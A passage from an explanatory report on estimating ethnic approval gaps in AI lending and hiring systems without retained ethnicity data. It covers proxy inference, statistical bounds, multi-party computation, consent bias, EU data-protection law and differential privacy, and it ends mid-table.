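The measured gap is 5.6 points instead of 8 because each label includes some people from the other group, which brings the two rates closer together. The measured gap is 0.7 times the true gap, where 0.7 is the share of people labelled A who belong to group A (0.9) minus the share of people labelled B who do (0.2). A lender that knew this factor could divide the measured gap by it to recover the 8 points.

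That repair fails if the errors are related to approval, which is likely when the method uses addresses. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the shares above imply that 229 members of group A carry the label B and 86 members of group B carry the label A. Suppose the 86 live in prosperous districts where most people belong to A, and 70% of them get a loan, while the 229 live in poorer districts where most people belong to B, and only 40% get one. The measured gap is then 18 points.

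The opposite can also happen. The 229 might be well-paid newcomers to cheap districts, with an approval rate of 70%, and the 86 might be students renting rooms in expensive districts, with a rate of 40%. Group B then seems slightly ahead.

| Who carries the wrong label | Approved, labelled A | Approved, labelled B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cross-section of each group | 59.2% | 53.6% | 5.6 points |
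| Prosperous members of B, poorer members of A | 66.3% | 48.2% | 18.1 points |
| Poorer members of B, prosperous members of A | 55.3% | 56.5% | −1.2 points |

In all three cases, the true gap is 8 points and 84% of the labels are correct. The lender therefore cannot use a vendor's accuracy figure to judge how far to trust the measured gap.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows that inferring people's group from their neighbourhood can greatly exaggerate the gap in approval rates between groups. In one example, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood, where 70 of 100 people belong to the advantaged group, and no one in a poor neighbourhood, where 30 of 100 do. The true gap is 40 percentage points, but labelling everyone by their neighbourhood's majority group makes it appear to be 100. In another example, the lender favours the disadvantaged group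 within each neighbourhood but approves far more people in the rich one. The same labelling makes a true gap of 10 points appear to be 46.

### Voters and insurance premiums in North Carolina

Real data show errors in both directions. North Carolina asks voters to state their race when they register, and its voter file is public. Xin and colleagues used first name, surname and ZIP code to infer the race of about 1.85 million voters in 100 ZIP codes. They then assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age, sex and ZIP code.

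The method's label matched voters' descriptions of themselves for 73.9% of those it labelled Black and 86.1% of those it labelled White. But it labelled only 65% of the 433,825 Black voters as Black, and it labelled 32% of them as White.

Xin and colleagues prove that a regression on such labels estimates each group's effect as a weighted average of the true effects of everyone who carries the label. This calculation gave the 59.2% in the lender's case. They also prove that the estimated differences between groups must shrink, on average, if the errors move equal numbers of people in both directions between any two groups. They describe the exchange between Black and White voters as comparatively balanced, but this overstates the balance, since 140,072 Black voters were labeled White and 82,036 White voters were labeled Black.

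To isolate the averaging effect, the researchers replaced each voter's premium with the average for that voter's self-reported race and ran the regression on the inferred labels. They then repeated it with the original premiums. The table gives the extra monthly premium compared with White voters.

| | Self-reported race | Averaging effect alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
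| Hispanic voters | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian voters | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

Averaging alone would have cut the difference for Black voters by about a third, but the inferred labels overstated it. Premiums and inferred labels both depend on ZIP code. The method assigned too many people to whichever group was over-represented in their area, so the label "Black" partly reflected living in a mostly Black ZIP code, where premiums were higher. After controlling for age, sex and the area's income, poverty and unemployment, the difference for Black voters was still overstated, at $2.27 by inferred race compared with $1.74 by self-reported race.

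These premiums are averages for a fictional driver and can vary only by place, age and sex, so the data probably overstate the influence of place. A lender whose model uses postal codes, as our lender's first model did, is in a similar position.

### Counting people in fractions

A lender can avoid labels by counting each applicant partly toward each group. The applicant with the 44% chance would count as 0.44 of a person in group B and 0.56 of a person in group A. Group B's estimated approval rate is then the sum of the group B fractions for approved applicants divided by the sum for all applicants. Chen and colleagues call this the weighted estimator. They call the approach with labels the thresholded estimator because it labels only people whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

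The error of the weighted estimator has a single source. With very large samples, they prove, it comes to

error in a group's rate = −(average covariance of membership and approval among people with the same proxy values) / (the group's share of applicants)

The covariance is negative for group B if its members are less likely to get a loan than members of group A with similar names and addresses. The estimate for B is then too high, the estimate for A is too low, and the lender understates the gap. If members of B are more likely to get one, the lender overstates the gap. In the example with a true gap of 10 points, the weighted estimate would be about 18, much closer than 46.

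Chen and colleagues tested both estimators on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which lenders had recorded race. They used only the applicant's census tract as the proxy, because the public records omit names. Thresholding overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting understated them. Raising the threshold increased the overstatement, and a threshold of 0.9 left 63% of applications without a label. Lowering it brought the estimates closer to the true gaps only because two opposite errors partly cancelled, so there is no reason to expect the same result on other data.

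Inferred attributes can severely understate the gap between groups. McCartan and colleagues sampled a million North Carolina voters and compared the shares of Black and White voters registered as Democrats. The true gap was 54.6 percentage points, but the weighted estimate was 24.1 and the thresholded estimate was 32.5.

Weighting gives the right answer if the lender predicts ethnicity from all of the model's inputs. An AI model's decision depends only on its inputs, so among people with identical inputs, ethnicity cannot be related to approval, and the covariance is zero. But no census table gives ethnicity by income and credit history together, so the lender would have to build this proxy in March from its 2,000 applicants, before deleting their answers. By October, job losses concentrated in group B would have changed the link between income and ethnicity that the proxy relies on. The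 lender would then attribute some of group B's new rejections to group A and miss part of the gap it was looking for.

### Recovering the gap from surnames

McCartan and colleagues propose a correction called BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation). It treats the approval rates in the two groups as unknowns and uses surnames to solve for them. Suppose that in one district, applicants whose surnames are 90% group A have an approval rate of 59.2%, and applicants whose surnames are 20% group A have a rate of 53.6%. If a and b are the two groups' true rates in percent,

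0.9a + 0.1b = 59.2 and 0.2a + 0.8b = 53.6

The only solution is a = 60 and b = 52, which gives the true gap of 8 points. A real dataset has thousands of surnames and therefore far more equations than unknowns, so BIRDiE fits a statistical model to all the equations at once. The model can let the rates differ between places while sharing information among them.

The equations hold only if surname is unrelated to approval among people with the same ethnicity, location and other recorded characteristics. This condition fails if a loan officer rejects people because their surnames sound foreign. A model that never receives the surname cannot discriminate in that way. The condition can still fail if "group B" combines communities with different surnames and different incomes, because part of the difference between those communities then looks like a difference between A and B. McCartan and colleagues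 suggest sorting surnames by more specific origin and repeating the analysis. If the result hardly changes, the condition is more plausible.

For the North Carolina voters, BIRDiE estimated the gap at 48.5 points, with an error about 80% smaller than the weighted estimator's. The remaining error of 6 points is small against a true gap of 55, but it would matter to a lender that needs to distinguish a gap of 8 points from one of 2. The error might be smaller where the gap is smaller, though the test does not establish that. The voter file is also an easy case in some respects, because McCartan and colleagues left out the 22% of records that had no stated race or that they could not match to addresses.

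Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, offer a simpler version for lending. They regress approval on the inferred race probabilities, which an analyst can do in any statistics package. The regression needs a stricter condition than BIRDiE, because both address and surname must be unrelated to approval within each racial group. A model that uses postal codes violates this condition. They therefore also propose inferring race from surnames alone, which removes the address condition but makes the estimates less precise.

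Fisher and colleagues at the company Stratyfy tested their approach on partly synthetic data based on Los Angeles mortgage applications from 2023. The typical error in the ratio of Black to White approval rates fell from 10.6 to 2.2 percentage points. This comparison changed both the estimator and the assumed racial mix of applicants, so it does not show how much each contributed. They also cite work by Greenwald and others on small-business loans, in which the estimated approval gap was 1.4 points using BISG with weighting and 2.3 points using inference from photographs.

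The correction, dividing the lender's 5.6 points by 0.7, also magnifies chance errors, so the margin of error on 2,000 applicants rises from about 4 points to about 6. But because the lender does not need anyone's answers, it can include every applicant, and with 20,000 applicants the margin falls to about 2 points. Including more applicants does not reduce the error from a false assumption.

### Bounds instead of a single figure

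An auditor who does not trust any of these assumptions can ask which gaps are compatible with the records. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that unless the proxy perfectly predicts either ethnicity or the outcomes, the records are compatible with more than one gap, however many applicants there are. They also derive the exact range. Among people with the same proxy values, let p be the share who belong to group B and q the share who get a loan. The share who both belong to B and get a loan lies between

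max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q)

Adding up these limits over all proxy values gives the smallest and largest possible gap.

The lender has 857 applicants labelled A. About 507 of them got a loan, and 86 of them actually belong to group B. The records don't show how many of those 86 got a loan, so it could be all of them or none. Of the 1,143 applicants labelled B, about 613 got a loan and 229 actually belong to group A, and again all or none of the 229 could have got one. Group A's true approval rate could therefore be anywhere from 35 percentage points higher than group B's to 28 points lower.

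The lender can narrow this range by working with individual surnames and districts instead of two labels. Kallus and colleagues found narrow ranges in drug dosing, where genetic data predicted race very well, and wide ranges in mortgage lending when the proxies were location and income. A wide range can still be useful if it excludes zero, because the auditor then knows that a gap exists without any assumption about names.

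Bounds can also be computed without inferring anything about individuals. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) imagine a bank that knows its applicants' savings and occupations, and a census table of occupation by ethnicity, so that occupation links the two. They generate every joint distribution of savings, occupation and ethnicity that fits both tables, to within a fine grid, and calculate the gap for each.

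In 25,000 simulated cases, the true gap always lay within the range, but the range was 57 points wide on average. The midpoint of the possible values was right on average, but in a single case it was typically off by about 15 points. Ramineni and colleagues tested this method only with three yes-or-no variables. In one test on real American income data, every possible value of the ratio between women's and men's rates fell below 0.8, a common warning level in US employment law. These bounds can therefore reveal a large disparity, but they would rarely detect a change from 2 points to 8.

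### Proxies go out of date

In March, while the lender still has its applicants' answers, it can check the proxy against them. It would learn that the proxy correctly labels 77% of group A's members and 91% of group B's, and that the gap measured with the proxy is 0.7 times the true gap. The lender can't repeat this check after it deletes the answers.

Suppose group B's share of applicants then falls from half to a quarter. Names and addresses are as informative as before, but members of A now make up a larger share of the people given each label, and only 57% of those labelled B belong to B. A true gap of 8 points is measured as 4.3. If the lender divides by the old factor of 0.7, it gets 6.1 and may wrongly report that the gap has narrowed.

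The lender can correct for this change if the proxy still labels 77% of A and 91% of B correctly. It can then work out from the share of applicants labelled B how many belong to B, and calculate a new factor. It cannot do this if those percentages have also changed. For example, when members of B move into mixed districts, more of them are labelled A, and the lender would wrongly conclude that fewer members of B were applying. Marriage and migration also change what surnames indicate. As McCartan and colleagues note, births, deaths and moves make census tables out of date as soon as they are published.

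The proxy may lose accuracy slowly. McCartan and colleagues used tables from the 2010 census for voters registered in October 2022, and the most likely group was still correct for almost 80% of them. But this is one measurement at one date, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to the error in an estimated gap between groups. The lender has to ask at least some of its own applicants for their ethnicity again to find out whether the proxy still works for them.

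This makes the proxy a worse replacement for the deleted data, but no less useful as a warning. A sudden jump in the measured gap means that something has changed in the approvals or the proxy, so the lender has a reason to investigate. A steady measured gap is less reassuring, because a deteriorating proxy can hide growth in the true gap.

### The audit of the Dutch student-grant algorithm

Auditors can also search for groups that a system treats differently, without choosing the groups in advance. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) tried this on the system that the Dutch student-grant agency used from 2012 to 2023 to choose students for address checks. The system was a simple points table in which a 21-year-old living between 2 and 5 kilometres from her parents scored 78 if she was in lower vocational education and 52 if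 she was at university. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk.

The auditors' method starts with all students in one cluster. It repeatedly takes the cluster in which high-risk status varies most and splits it into two groups of students with similar education, age and distance from their parents. It keeps a split if both groups are large enough and at least one has a high-risk rate no lower than the original cluster's. Because such a search will find differences even in noise, the auditors set aside 20% of the students and used them only to test the clusters.

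They found three clusters among 214,599 students for 2014. They compared the clusters with figures from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which had counted grant recipients by origin for each combination of education, age and distance.

| Students in the cluster | Number | High risk | Estimated share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at university, mostly far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
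| Mostly in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often in vocational education, close to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The data for 2019 showed the same pattern in two clusters, with high-risk rates of 17% and 46% and estimated shares of 14% and 36%.

The clusters showed that the system often selected vocational students who lived near their parents, which anyone could have read in the points table. The clusters alone could not have shown the link with migration background, which came from the official figures. Holstege and colleagues therefore treat clustering as a starting point for experts, not as proof of discrimination. Clustering should be more useful for a complex model whose rules no one can read.

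The official figures can confirm the clusters and also provide an estimate of the high-risk rate for each group. If students in the same cluster were equally likely to be high risk whatever their background, the table implies a rate of about 28% for students with a non-European background and 18% for the others. An estimate from every combination of education, age and distance would be better, because the score depended on almost nothing else. Weighting works in this situation because the official table covers nearly all the system's inputs.

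A lender could rarely repeat this. The statistics office had counted the grant recipients, not the general population, and the system had three main inputs with 160 possible combinations. A credit model may have hundreds of inputs. Migration background also differs from ethnicity, since a student whose grandparents came from Suriname may count as Dutch.

### Is an inferred ethnicity special-category data?

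The EU's Court of Justice has not ruled on ethnicity inferred from surnames, but its judgments on other inferences suggest that it would count as special-category data. In 2022 the Court held that the name of an official's partner was special-category data because it could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the ban on processing such data applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the company was not trying to obtain it. In 2024 it held that orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even if the customer is only probably the patient.

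Whether names count as special-category data should depend on how a company uses them. A surname in a loan file is ordinary data, but a column that the lender calculates to sort applicants by ethnicity is hard to describe as anything but data about ethnicity. The lender could argue that a 56% chance of belonging to group A reveals nothing, and that if every hint of ethnicity counted, every list of surnames would be special-category data. A test based on use would not cover ordinary lists of surnames. The GDPR treats photographs similarly, as they become biometric data only when someone processes them by technical means that identify a person.

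If that is right, the lender cannot avoid Article 4a by using a proxy. It needs the article's permission or explicit consent before it infers anyone's ethnicity, and it must delete the inferred column once it has corrected the bias. Inferring ethnicity again in October requires the same justification as collecting real answers. The last-resort rule does not require the lender to try a proxy first either, because an inferred ethnicity is not the "other data" that the rule prefers. Real answers may be easier to defend, because they are more accurate and people know that they gave them.

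Deleting inferred attributes also protects people less than deleting the answers they gave. The lender keeps the names and addresses, so the lender, a new owner or a hostile government can recreate the inferences within minutes. The deletion condition therefore never fully protected groups with distinctive surnames.

The lender has a better legal argument if it never creates the column of inferred ethnicities. It could instead count applications and approvals for each surname in each district, then use BIRDiE's equations to combine the counts with public figures on how common each surname is in each group. Those figures describe surnames, not applicants. The argument is weakest for rare surnames, where a count may describe a single family. Bounds from separate tables, and clusters of similar students, are safer because they assign no ethnicity to anyone, but they are also the least useful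 for determining whether the lender's gap is 2 points or 8.

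## Can gaps be computed from data that no one can read?

Two organisations can count approvals by ethnic group even though neither can read anyone's ethnicity. Each person's ethnicity is split into two numbers, and each organisation holds one, which reveals nothing without the other. The counts are exact, so this method avoids the errors that come from guessing ethnicity from surnames and addresses. But people must still agree to give their ethnicity, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse. The law also probably treats the stored numbers as ethnicity data, which limits how long a company may keep them.

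### Splitting an answer into two shares

Suppose an independent body, the trusted third party, asks the lender's applicants for their ethnicity and codes each answer as 1 for group B or 0 for group A. For an applicant in group B, it picks a random number, say 37, as a mask. It adds the mask to her code and sends the result, 38, to the lender. It keeps the negative of the mask, −37. The two numbers add up to her code, 1. Cryptographers call this secret sharing, and each of the two numbers is a share.

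With ordinary whole numbers, the scheme occasionally reveals someone's code. If masks run from 0 to 99, a share of 100 must come from code 1, and a share of 0 from code 0. Real protocols prevent this with modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. If they wrap at 100, −37 becomes 63, and 38 + 63 = 101 becomes 1. Every share from 0 to 99 is then equally likely for either code. A lender that sees 38 cannot tell whether the code was 1 with a mask of 37 or 0 with a mask of 38, however much computing power it has. *PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022), a software library for fairness audits, wraps at a power of two large enough not to distort the results.

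### Counting approvals by group

The parties can calculate with the shares without reassembling any applicant's code. This is multi-party computation (MPC), in which several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. *Privacy by Design*, a guide from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of three companies that want to study their sector together but cannot show each other their figures.

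Here are four applicants, with numbers that wrap at 100. Neither party can see the second column.

| Applicant | Group code | Lender's share | Third party's share | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 38 | 63 | Approved |
| 2 | 0 | 82 | 18 | Approved |
| 3 | 1 | 76 | 25 | Refused |
| 4 | 1 | 51 | 50 | Approved |

The lender tells the third party which applicants it approved, using reference numbers instead of names. Each party adds up its own shares for the three approved applicants. The lender gets 171, which wraps to 71, and the third party gets 131, which wraps to 31. They exchange only these totals. Since 71 + 31 = 102, which wraps to 2, two of the approved applicants belong to group B. The same sum over all four applicants gives 47 + 56 = 103, which wraps to 3. The lender has therefore approved two of the three applicants in group B and the only one in group A.

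Some counts need multiplication. To count women in group B when both attributes are secret, the parties must multiply two codes for each person. If the lender holds a₁ and b₁ and the third party holds a₂ and b₂, the product is

(a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) = a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂b₂

Each party can calculate one of these terms alone, but the two middle terms combine numbers from both. In standard protocols, the parties calculate those two by exchanging more masked numbers, which takes time. Pentyala and colleagues use this kind of multiplication to count true positives, multiplying three values of 0 or 1 for each person. In the lender's case, the values would record whether the applicant would repay, whether the model approved the loan and whether the applicant belongs to group B.

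Shares stay attached to individual applications, so in October the lender could run a retrained model on the March applications and count the new approvals by group without asking anyone again. It could not do this with stored totals. It would still need answers from new applicants to learn whether the population had changed.

### Earlier systems

Researchers combined MPC with fairness tests well before the AI Act. In 2018 Kilbertus and others published a system for training a simple model with equal approval rates. According to Pentyala and colleagues, one of its two servers could still read the audit data. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) describes protocols to train, check and contest decision models without users disclosing their sensitive data or companies disclosing their models. *PrivFair* extended the approach to more kinds of model and more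 measures of fairness, and hid both the model and the audit data. Outside AI, the Boston Women's Workforce Council has used MPC to compare pay by gender and race while keeping each participant's data confidential.

*PrivFair* assumes that an investigator already holds the audit data. A lender that has deleted its ethnicity data also needs a way to ask for it.

### The hiring protocol, from consent to dashboard

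He and colleagues designed such a system for hiring. The job platform sends each candidate to a web page run by the third party, with a reference number in place of a name. The candidate can state attributes such as ethnicity or disability there, or decline. The third party codes each answer as a number, using −1 for anyone who declines. It splits every number into shares, including the −1s, so the hiring company receives a share for every candidate and cannot tell who declined. The third party immediately deletes the original answer and the mask.

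The third party can read the answer until that deletion. A stricter design could split the answer in the candidate's browser, so that the third party would never see it.

He and colleagues are inconsistent about when candidates answer. Their legal argument depends on asking candidates only after they know the outcome, so that nobody feels pressured to agree. But in the technical description, the platform redirects candidates as soon as they apply.

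At regular intervals, the company and the third party test each secret code against each group, discard the −1s and combine the rest with the company's records. They can compare how many candidates each group supplies, how prominently the system ranks them, and how many get an interview or a job. They can also compare success rates among qualified candidates. But a large platform cannot label every candidate by hand, so it would have to use an algorithm's matching score to decide who is qualified, and that score may be biased.

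Each group's rate comes with a confidence interval, which for 95% confidence is roughly

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n)

where n is the number of people in the group who answered. With 1,000 answers and a rate of 52%, the margin is about 3 points either way, but with 25 answers it is about 20. (He and colleagues recommend other formulas for samples that small.)

The results appear on a dashboard that compares job offers, job titles, companies and the whole platform. It can show an alert when a gap passes a set threshold. He and colleagues also want it to report two averages, one that gives large employers more weight and one that counts every employer equally. With only the first, a large employer that treats groups alike could hide several small ones that do not.

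### The test on 1.8 million applications

He and his colleagues first checked the arithmetic on pools of 10 to 10,000 simulated candidates. On average, the results differed from an ordinary calculation by about a billionth. InfoJobs, the Spanish job platform, then ran the system on 1,778,532 applications that 687,638 people had made for 8,429 jobs between January and June 2024. The run took about 46 minutes on a computing cluster.

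The test used only gender and three age bands, which candidates had volunteered in ordinary use of the platform, not for fairness monitoring. No independent third party took part. InfoJobs acted as both parties and stored the two sets of shares separately.

The test is good evidence that a large platform can handle the calculations. It does not show how many candidates would tell an outside body their ethnicity. Two separate organisations would also have to exchange messages over a network, which could slow the run.

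A data scientist, with help from colleagues, needed about five months and spent most of it joining up the platform's data, preparing the figures and improving the dashboard. Making sure that sales staff, developers and clients drew the right conclusions from the figures was harder than this work or the cryptography. The team also struggled to set legally meaningful thresholds, which limited the dashboard's immediate use for automatic alerts.

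Small numbers would also make it hard to measure gaps by ethnicity. The average job in the test attracted 211 applications. If a tenth came from group B and half of those people answered, the company would have about 11 answers and a margin of error of roughly 30 percentage points either way. It could compare groups across the platform or within a common job title, but rarely for a single job.

### What the privacy guarantee assumes

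The guarantee holds only if the two parties never pool their shares, since combining them would let the parties read every answer. He and colleagues consider this realistic when the parties are a company and an outside auditor with different interests.

Splitting the data also makes deletion easier to enforce. If the third party deletes its shares, the lender's shares become useless random numbers, so the third party can end the monitoring without the lender's cooperation. A lender that held the ethnicity data alone could quietly keep it too long.

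He and colleagues also assume that both parties follow the protocol, even if they are curious about the data. A dishonest lender could enter only one applicant as approved and run the count. If group B then had one approval, the lender would know that this applicant belonged to B. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warns that someone acting in bad faith can compromise a protocol, which may expose the inputs or make the results wrong. *PrivFair* includes versions that protect against parties who break the rules, but they require more computation. Even these versions cannot verify that a lender enters the decisions it really made.

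Results for very small groups can reveal which group a person belongs to, even when everyone is honest. In the example with four applicants, three belong to group B and two of those three got a loan, so the one applicant the lender refused must belong to B. Cryptography cannot prevent this, because the lender can work it out from the published result. The parties must therefore withhold results for small groups. He and colleagues call for minimum numbers, mainly because small samples are unreliable, but do not specify them.

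A minimum group size may not be enough if the parties publish results often. InfoJobs designed its dashboard for daily monitoring, down to individual jobs. If group B's total for a job rises from 20 to 21 on a day with one new applicant, the company knows that the applicant belongs to group B. The parties could publish less often or add random noise to the results.

### Are the shares still ethnicity data?

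Whether a share counts as personal data is unsettled. Roseman Labs, which sells MPC software, says in its user guide *Am I legally allowed to use sensitive data?* that it does, because the parties can reconstruct the original. This view carries some weight, since the software would be easier to sell if shares were anonymous. Lawyers at SODA, a European research project, thought MPC might de-identify data well enough to meet the GDPR's test for anonymity, which is that nobody could identify a person by means "reasonably likely to be used". In *Multi-Party Computation in the GDPR*, Helminger and Rechberger (2022) found little research on whether MPC complied with the GDPR, although the technique was relatively mature.

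In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data may fall outside the definition of personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. The lender could argue by analogy. It knows who its applicants are, but it cannot learn anyone's ethnicity from the number 38 without the matching number, which the third party is not allowed to hand over.

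The argument is weaker for the two parties together. They store the shares to use everyone's ethnicity in a calculation, and they can compute anything from the shares that they could compute from a readable list. A lender should therefore assume that the shares are special-category data, though well protected.

If so, the deletion condition covers them whenever a company relies on Article 4a. In the text published in the Official Journal of the European Union, "privacy-preserving measures" and deletion are separate conditions, and a company must meet both. Splitting the data helps meet the first condition but not the second. Deleting the original answers doesn't satisfy the deletion condition, because the two sets of shares preserve all the information in them. The lender would have to delete its shares once it had corrected the bias.

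Article 4a's ban on passing the data to "other parties" is a further obstacle. The ban covers sending as well as access, so a lender that collected ethnicity data itself and sent one share to an outside body might break it even if that body could read nothing. The lender could instead hire the outside body as a processor, the GDPR's term for a contractor that handles data on another organisation's instructions, but it is unclear whether a processor counts as one of the "other parties". This would also weaken the protection, because the lender could instruct the processor to hand over the shares.

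In the hiring protocol, the outside body collects the data with candidates' explicit consent. He and colleagues rely on consent because they read the AI Act's permission as covering only the data used to develop a system. The outside body could not use Article 4a itself anyway, since the article covers only providers and deployers. The article's conditions on deletion and on access by other parties apply only to processing that relies on it, so they would probably not bind a scheme based on consent, but the GDPR's general limit on storage would. The protocol keeps both sets of shares and has no step for deleting them, so a real monitoring programme would have to set a deletion date and tell candidates about it.

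### Would people give their data?

*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 833 job seekers in European countries and analysed 795 of the responses. Participants saw the method explained in pictures and had to answer three questions about it correctly before continuing. They then ranked seven features of a monitoring scheme by importance and made five choices between pairs of imaginary schemes, with the option of rejecting both. From these choices, the researchers calculated how much each feature mattered in practice. If all seven had mattered equally, each would have scored about 14%.

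| Feature | Importance in the ranking | Importance in the choices |
|---|---|---|
| How the scheme protects the data | 19.1% | 15.1% |
| What information it collects | 17.6% | 10.8% |
| Which fairness goal it serves | 12.0% | 19.2% |
| Payment | 7.8% | 23.6% |

People ranked privacy well above payment, but payment influenced their choices most. The researchers suggest that people focus more on the benefits once they can see concrete safeguards.

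Part of the difference probably comes from the options people were given. Every hypothetical scheme anonymised and encrypted the data, and some also split it between organisations. The choices therefore showed how much people valued that extra protection, but not how they would react to having no protection at all. Payment ranged from nothing to a $5 gift card, and would probably have mattered less if the maximum had been $1.

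Participants also rated each feature separately, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. Splitting the data raised the average rating for data protection from 76 to 86. Research centres scored 77 as a place to store the data, non-profit organisations 73 and commercial companies 57, which suggests that a lender should avoid a commercial third party. A scheme without payment scored 40, compared with 80 for one that paid $5. This is awkward for a system that depends on free consent, and the researchers recommend moderate payments. Asking for more information, including qualifications and hiring decisions, raised the score from 67 to 75, perhaps because participants thought this would make their data more useful.

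These ratings do not predict how many candidates would answer. The participants were judging imaginary schemes, and all of them had joined a website that pays people to take part in research.

The survey gives some reason to doubt that minorities would be especially reluctant. Non-white participants gave an average score of 80 to basic protection without splitting, compared with 74 among white participants. But the survey did not test whether willingness depends on the decision a person received, which matters more for measuring a gap.

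### How selective donation distorts the gap

Suppose that in October 1,000 people from each group apply to the lender, and it approves 60% of group A and 52% of group B. The third party then asks all of them for their ethnicity. The measured gap depends on who answers:

| Who answers | Measured rate, A | Measured rate, B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of A and 30% of B, whatever the decision | 60% | 52% | 8 points |
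| In both groups, 60% of those approved and 45% of those refused | 66.7% | 59.1% | 7.6 points |
| 50% of A; in B, 60% of those approved and 45% of those refused | 60% | 59.1% | 0.9 points |
| 50% of A; in B, 45% of those approved and 60% of those refused | 60% | 44.8% | 15.2 points |

A low response rate in group B by itself only makes the estimate less precise. The estimated gap is also nearly right if approval affects willingness to answer in the same way in both groups, but it is badly wrong if the effect differs between them. In the third row, rejected members of group B are less willing to answer, and the estimated gap almost disappears. In the last row, they are more willing to answer, perhaps because they suspect discrimination, and the estimated gap nearly doubles.

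The confidence interval does not reveal the error. In the third row, 528 members of group B answer, so the interval around 59.1% extends about 4 points either way and excludes the true rate of 52%.

This conflicts with the rules on consent. People are freer to refuse if the third party asks them after the decision, but the decision can then influence who answers. Asking between the application and the decision would remove that influence, although people who expect to be rejected might still behave differently. It would also bring back the pressure that makes consent doubtful. He and colleagues leave open how outcomes affect people's willingness to answer.

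One possible correction is to give approved people less weight and refused people more. The parties could work out the weights because the lender knows that it approved 56% of all applicants, and the secure calculation could show that, in the third row, 59.5% of those who answered had been approved. In the second row, this correction restores the true rates of 60% and 52%. In the third, it changes the rates to 56.5% and 55.5%, so the gap is still only about 1 point. The correction works only if approval affects willingness to answer equally in both groups, which the parties cannot check from the answers they have.

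They could also predict the missing answers inside the secure calculation, using other information about the applicants. That would bring back the errors of inferred attributes and assign an ethnicity to people who had declined to state one.

The most cautious option is to calculate the largest and smallest gaps that the missing answers allow. In the third row, 972 people did not answer, and any of them could belong to either group. Group A's approval rate could be anywhere from 49 points above group B's to 48 points below it. He and colleagues accept that such ranges may be too wide to act on. Even if 90% of both approved and rejected applicants in each group answered, the range would run from 17 points in favour of group A to 3 points in favour of group B.

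## Can stored statistics or synthetic records stand in for the data?

The lender must delete its ethnicity data in March, but it can keep the totals, which are 600 approvals among 1,000 applicants in group A and 580 among 1,000 in group B. Before deleting the real records, it could also use them to generate synthetic ones, which describe invented applicants whose incomes, districts and ethnicities occur in roughly the same combinations. The totals are accurate and fairly easy to make anonymous, but they show only how the old model treated the March applicants. The lender can run the synthetic records through a new model, but in published tests large gaps between groups have often shrunk or vanished in such records.

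### When stored material counts as anonymous

The deletion condition applies to personal data, so the lender may keep anonymous data. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data is anonymous if it does not relate to an identified or identifiable person. The guidelines are still a draft, and the EDPB took comments on them until 30 October 2026. Inside Privacy's legal commentary *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) distinguishes two ways to meet this definition. Either the information is not about an individual, or the individual is not identifiable. A count such as "580 of 1,000 approved" meets the definition in the first way because it is not about any individual.

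Small counts, however, can reveal individuals' protected attributes. If a table shows that the only two applicants from one village both belonged to group B, the lender can look them up by address and learn their ethnicity. An outsider might not be able to identify them. The law firm Sidley, in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), explains that under the draft the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. This works against the lender, which can identify people in the table because it still holds every applicant's name, address and income.

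Synthetic records are invented, but a generator that fits the real data too closely may reproduce an unusual applicant almost exactly. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) warn in *Access Denied* that synthetic data is not necessarily exempt from the GDPR, because a risk of re-identification can remain. If the lender could recognise a real applicant in the synthetic file and see her ethnicity, it would have to delete that file too.

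The answer can also change over time. Another law firm, Van Bael & Bellis, advises companies in *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines* (2026) to reassess anonymised datasets periodically, because re-identification techniques keep improving. The lender may therefore have to delete a file later, even if it was right to keep it at first.

### Differential privacy and its budget

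Differential privacy limits by mathematics what anyone can learn about one person from a published result. A procedure M, such as counting approvals and adding random noise, has this property if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set S of possible results. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. With a budget of 0.5, no result is more than 1.65 times as likely with a particular applicant in the data as without her. With a budget of 10, the factor is about 22,000. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, give typical values between 0.01 and about 1, but note that budgets in practice run up to 10 and that Apple reports using 4 or 8.

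Budgets add up, so two results at 0.5 each use 1 in total. Further calculation with a noisy result uses no more of the budget, so the lender could analyse its noisy March totals for years without weakening anyone's protection.

One person can change a count by at most one. The usual method adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and has a standard deviation of √2/ε for a count. With a budget of 0.5, that is about 2.8 people, so the lender might store 583 approvals in group B instead of 580. If everyone knows the group sizes and the true approval rate is 58%, the noise compares with ordinary chance error as follows:

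| People in the group | Privacy noise (standard deviation) | Chance error (standard deviation) |
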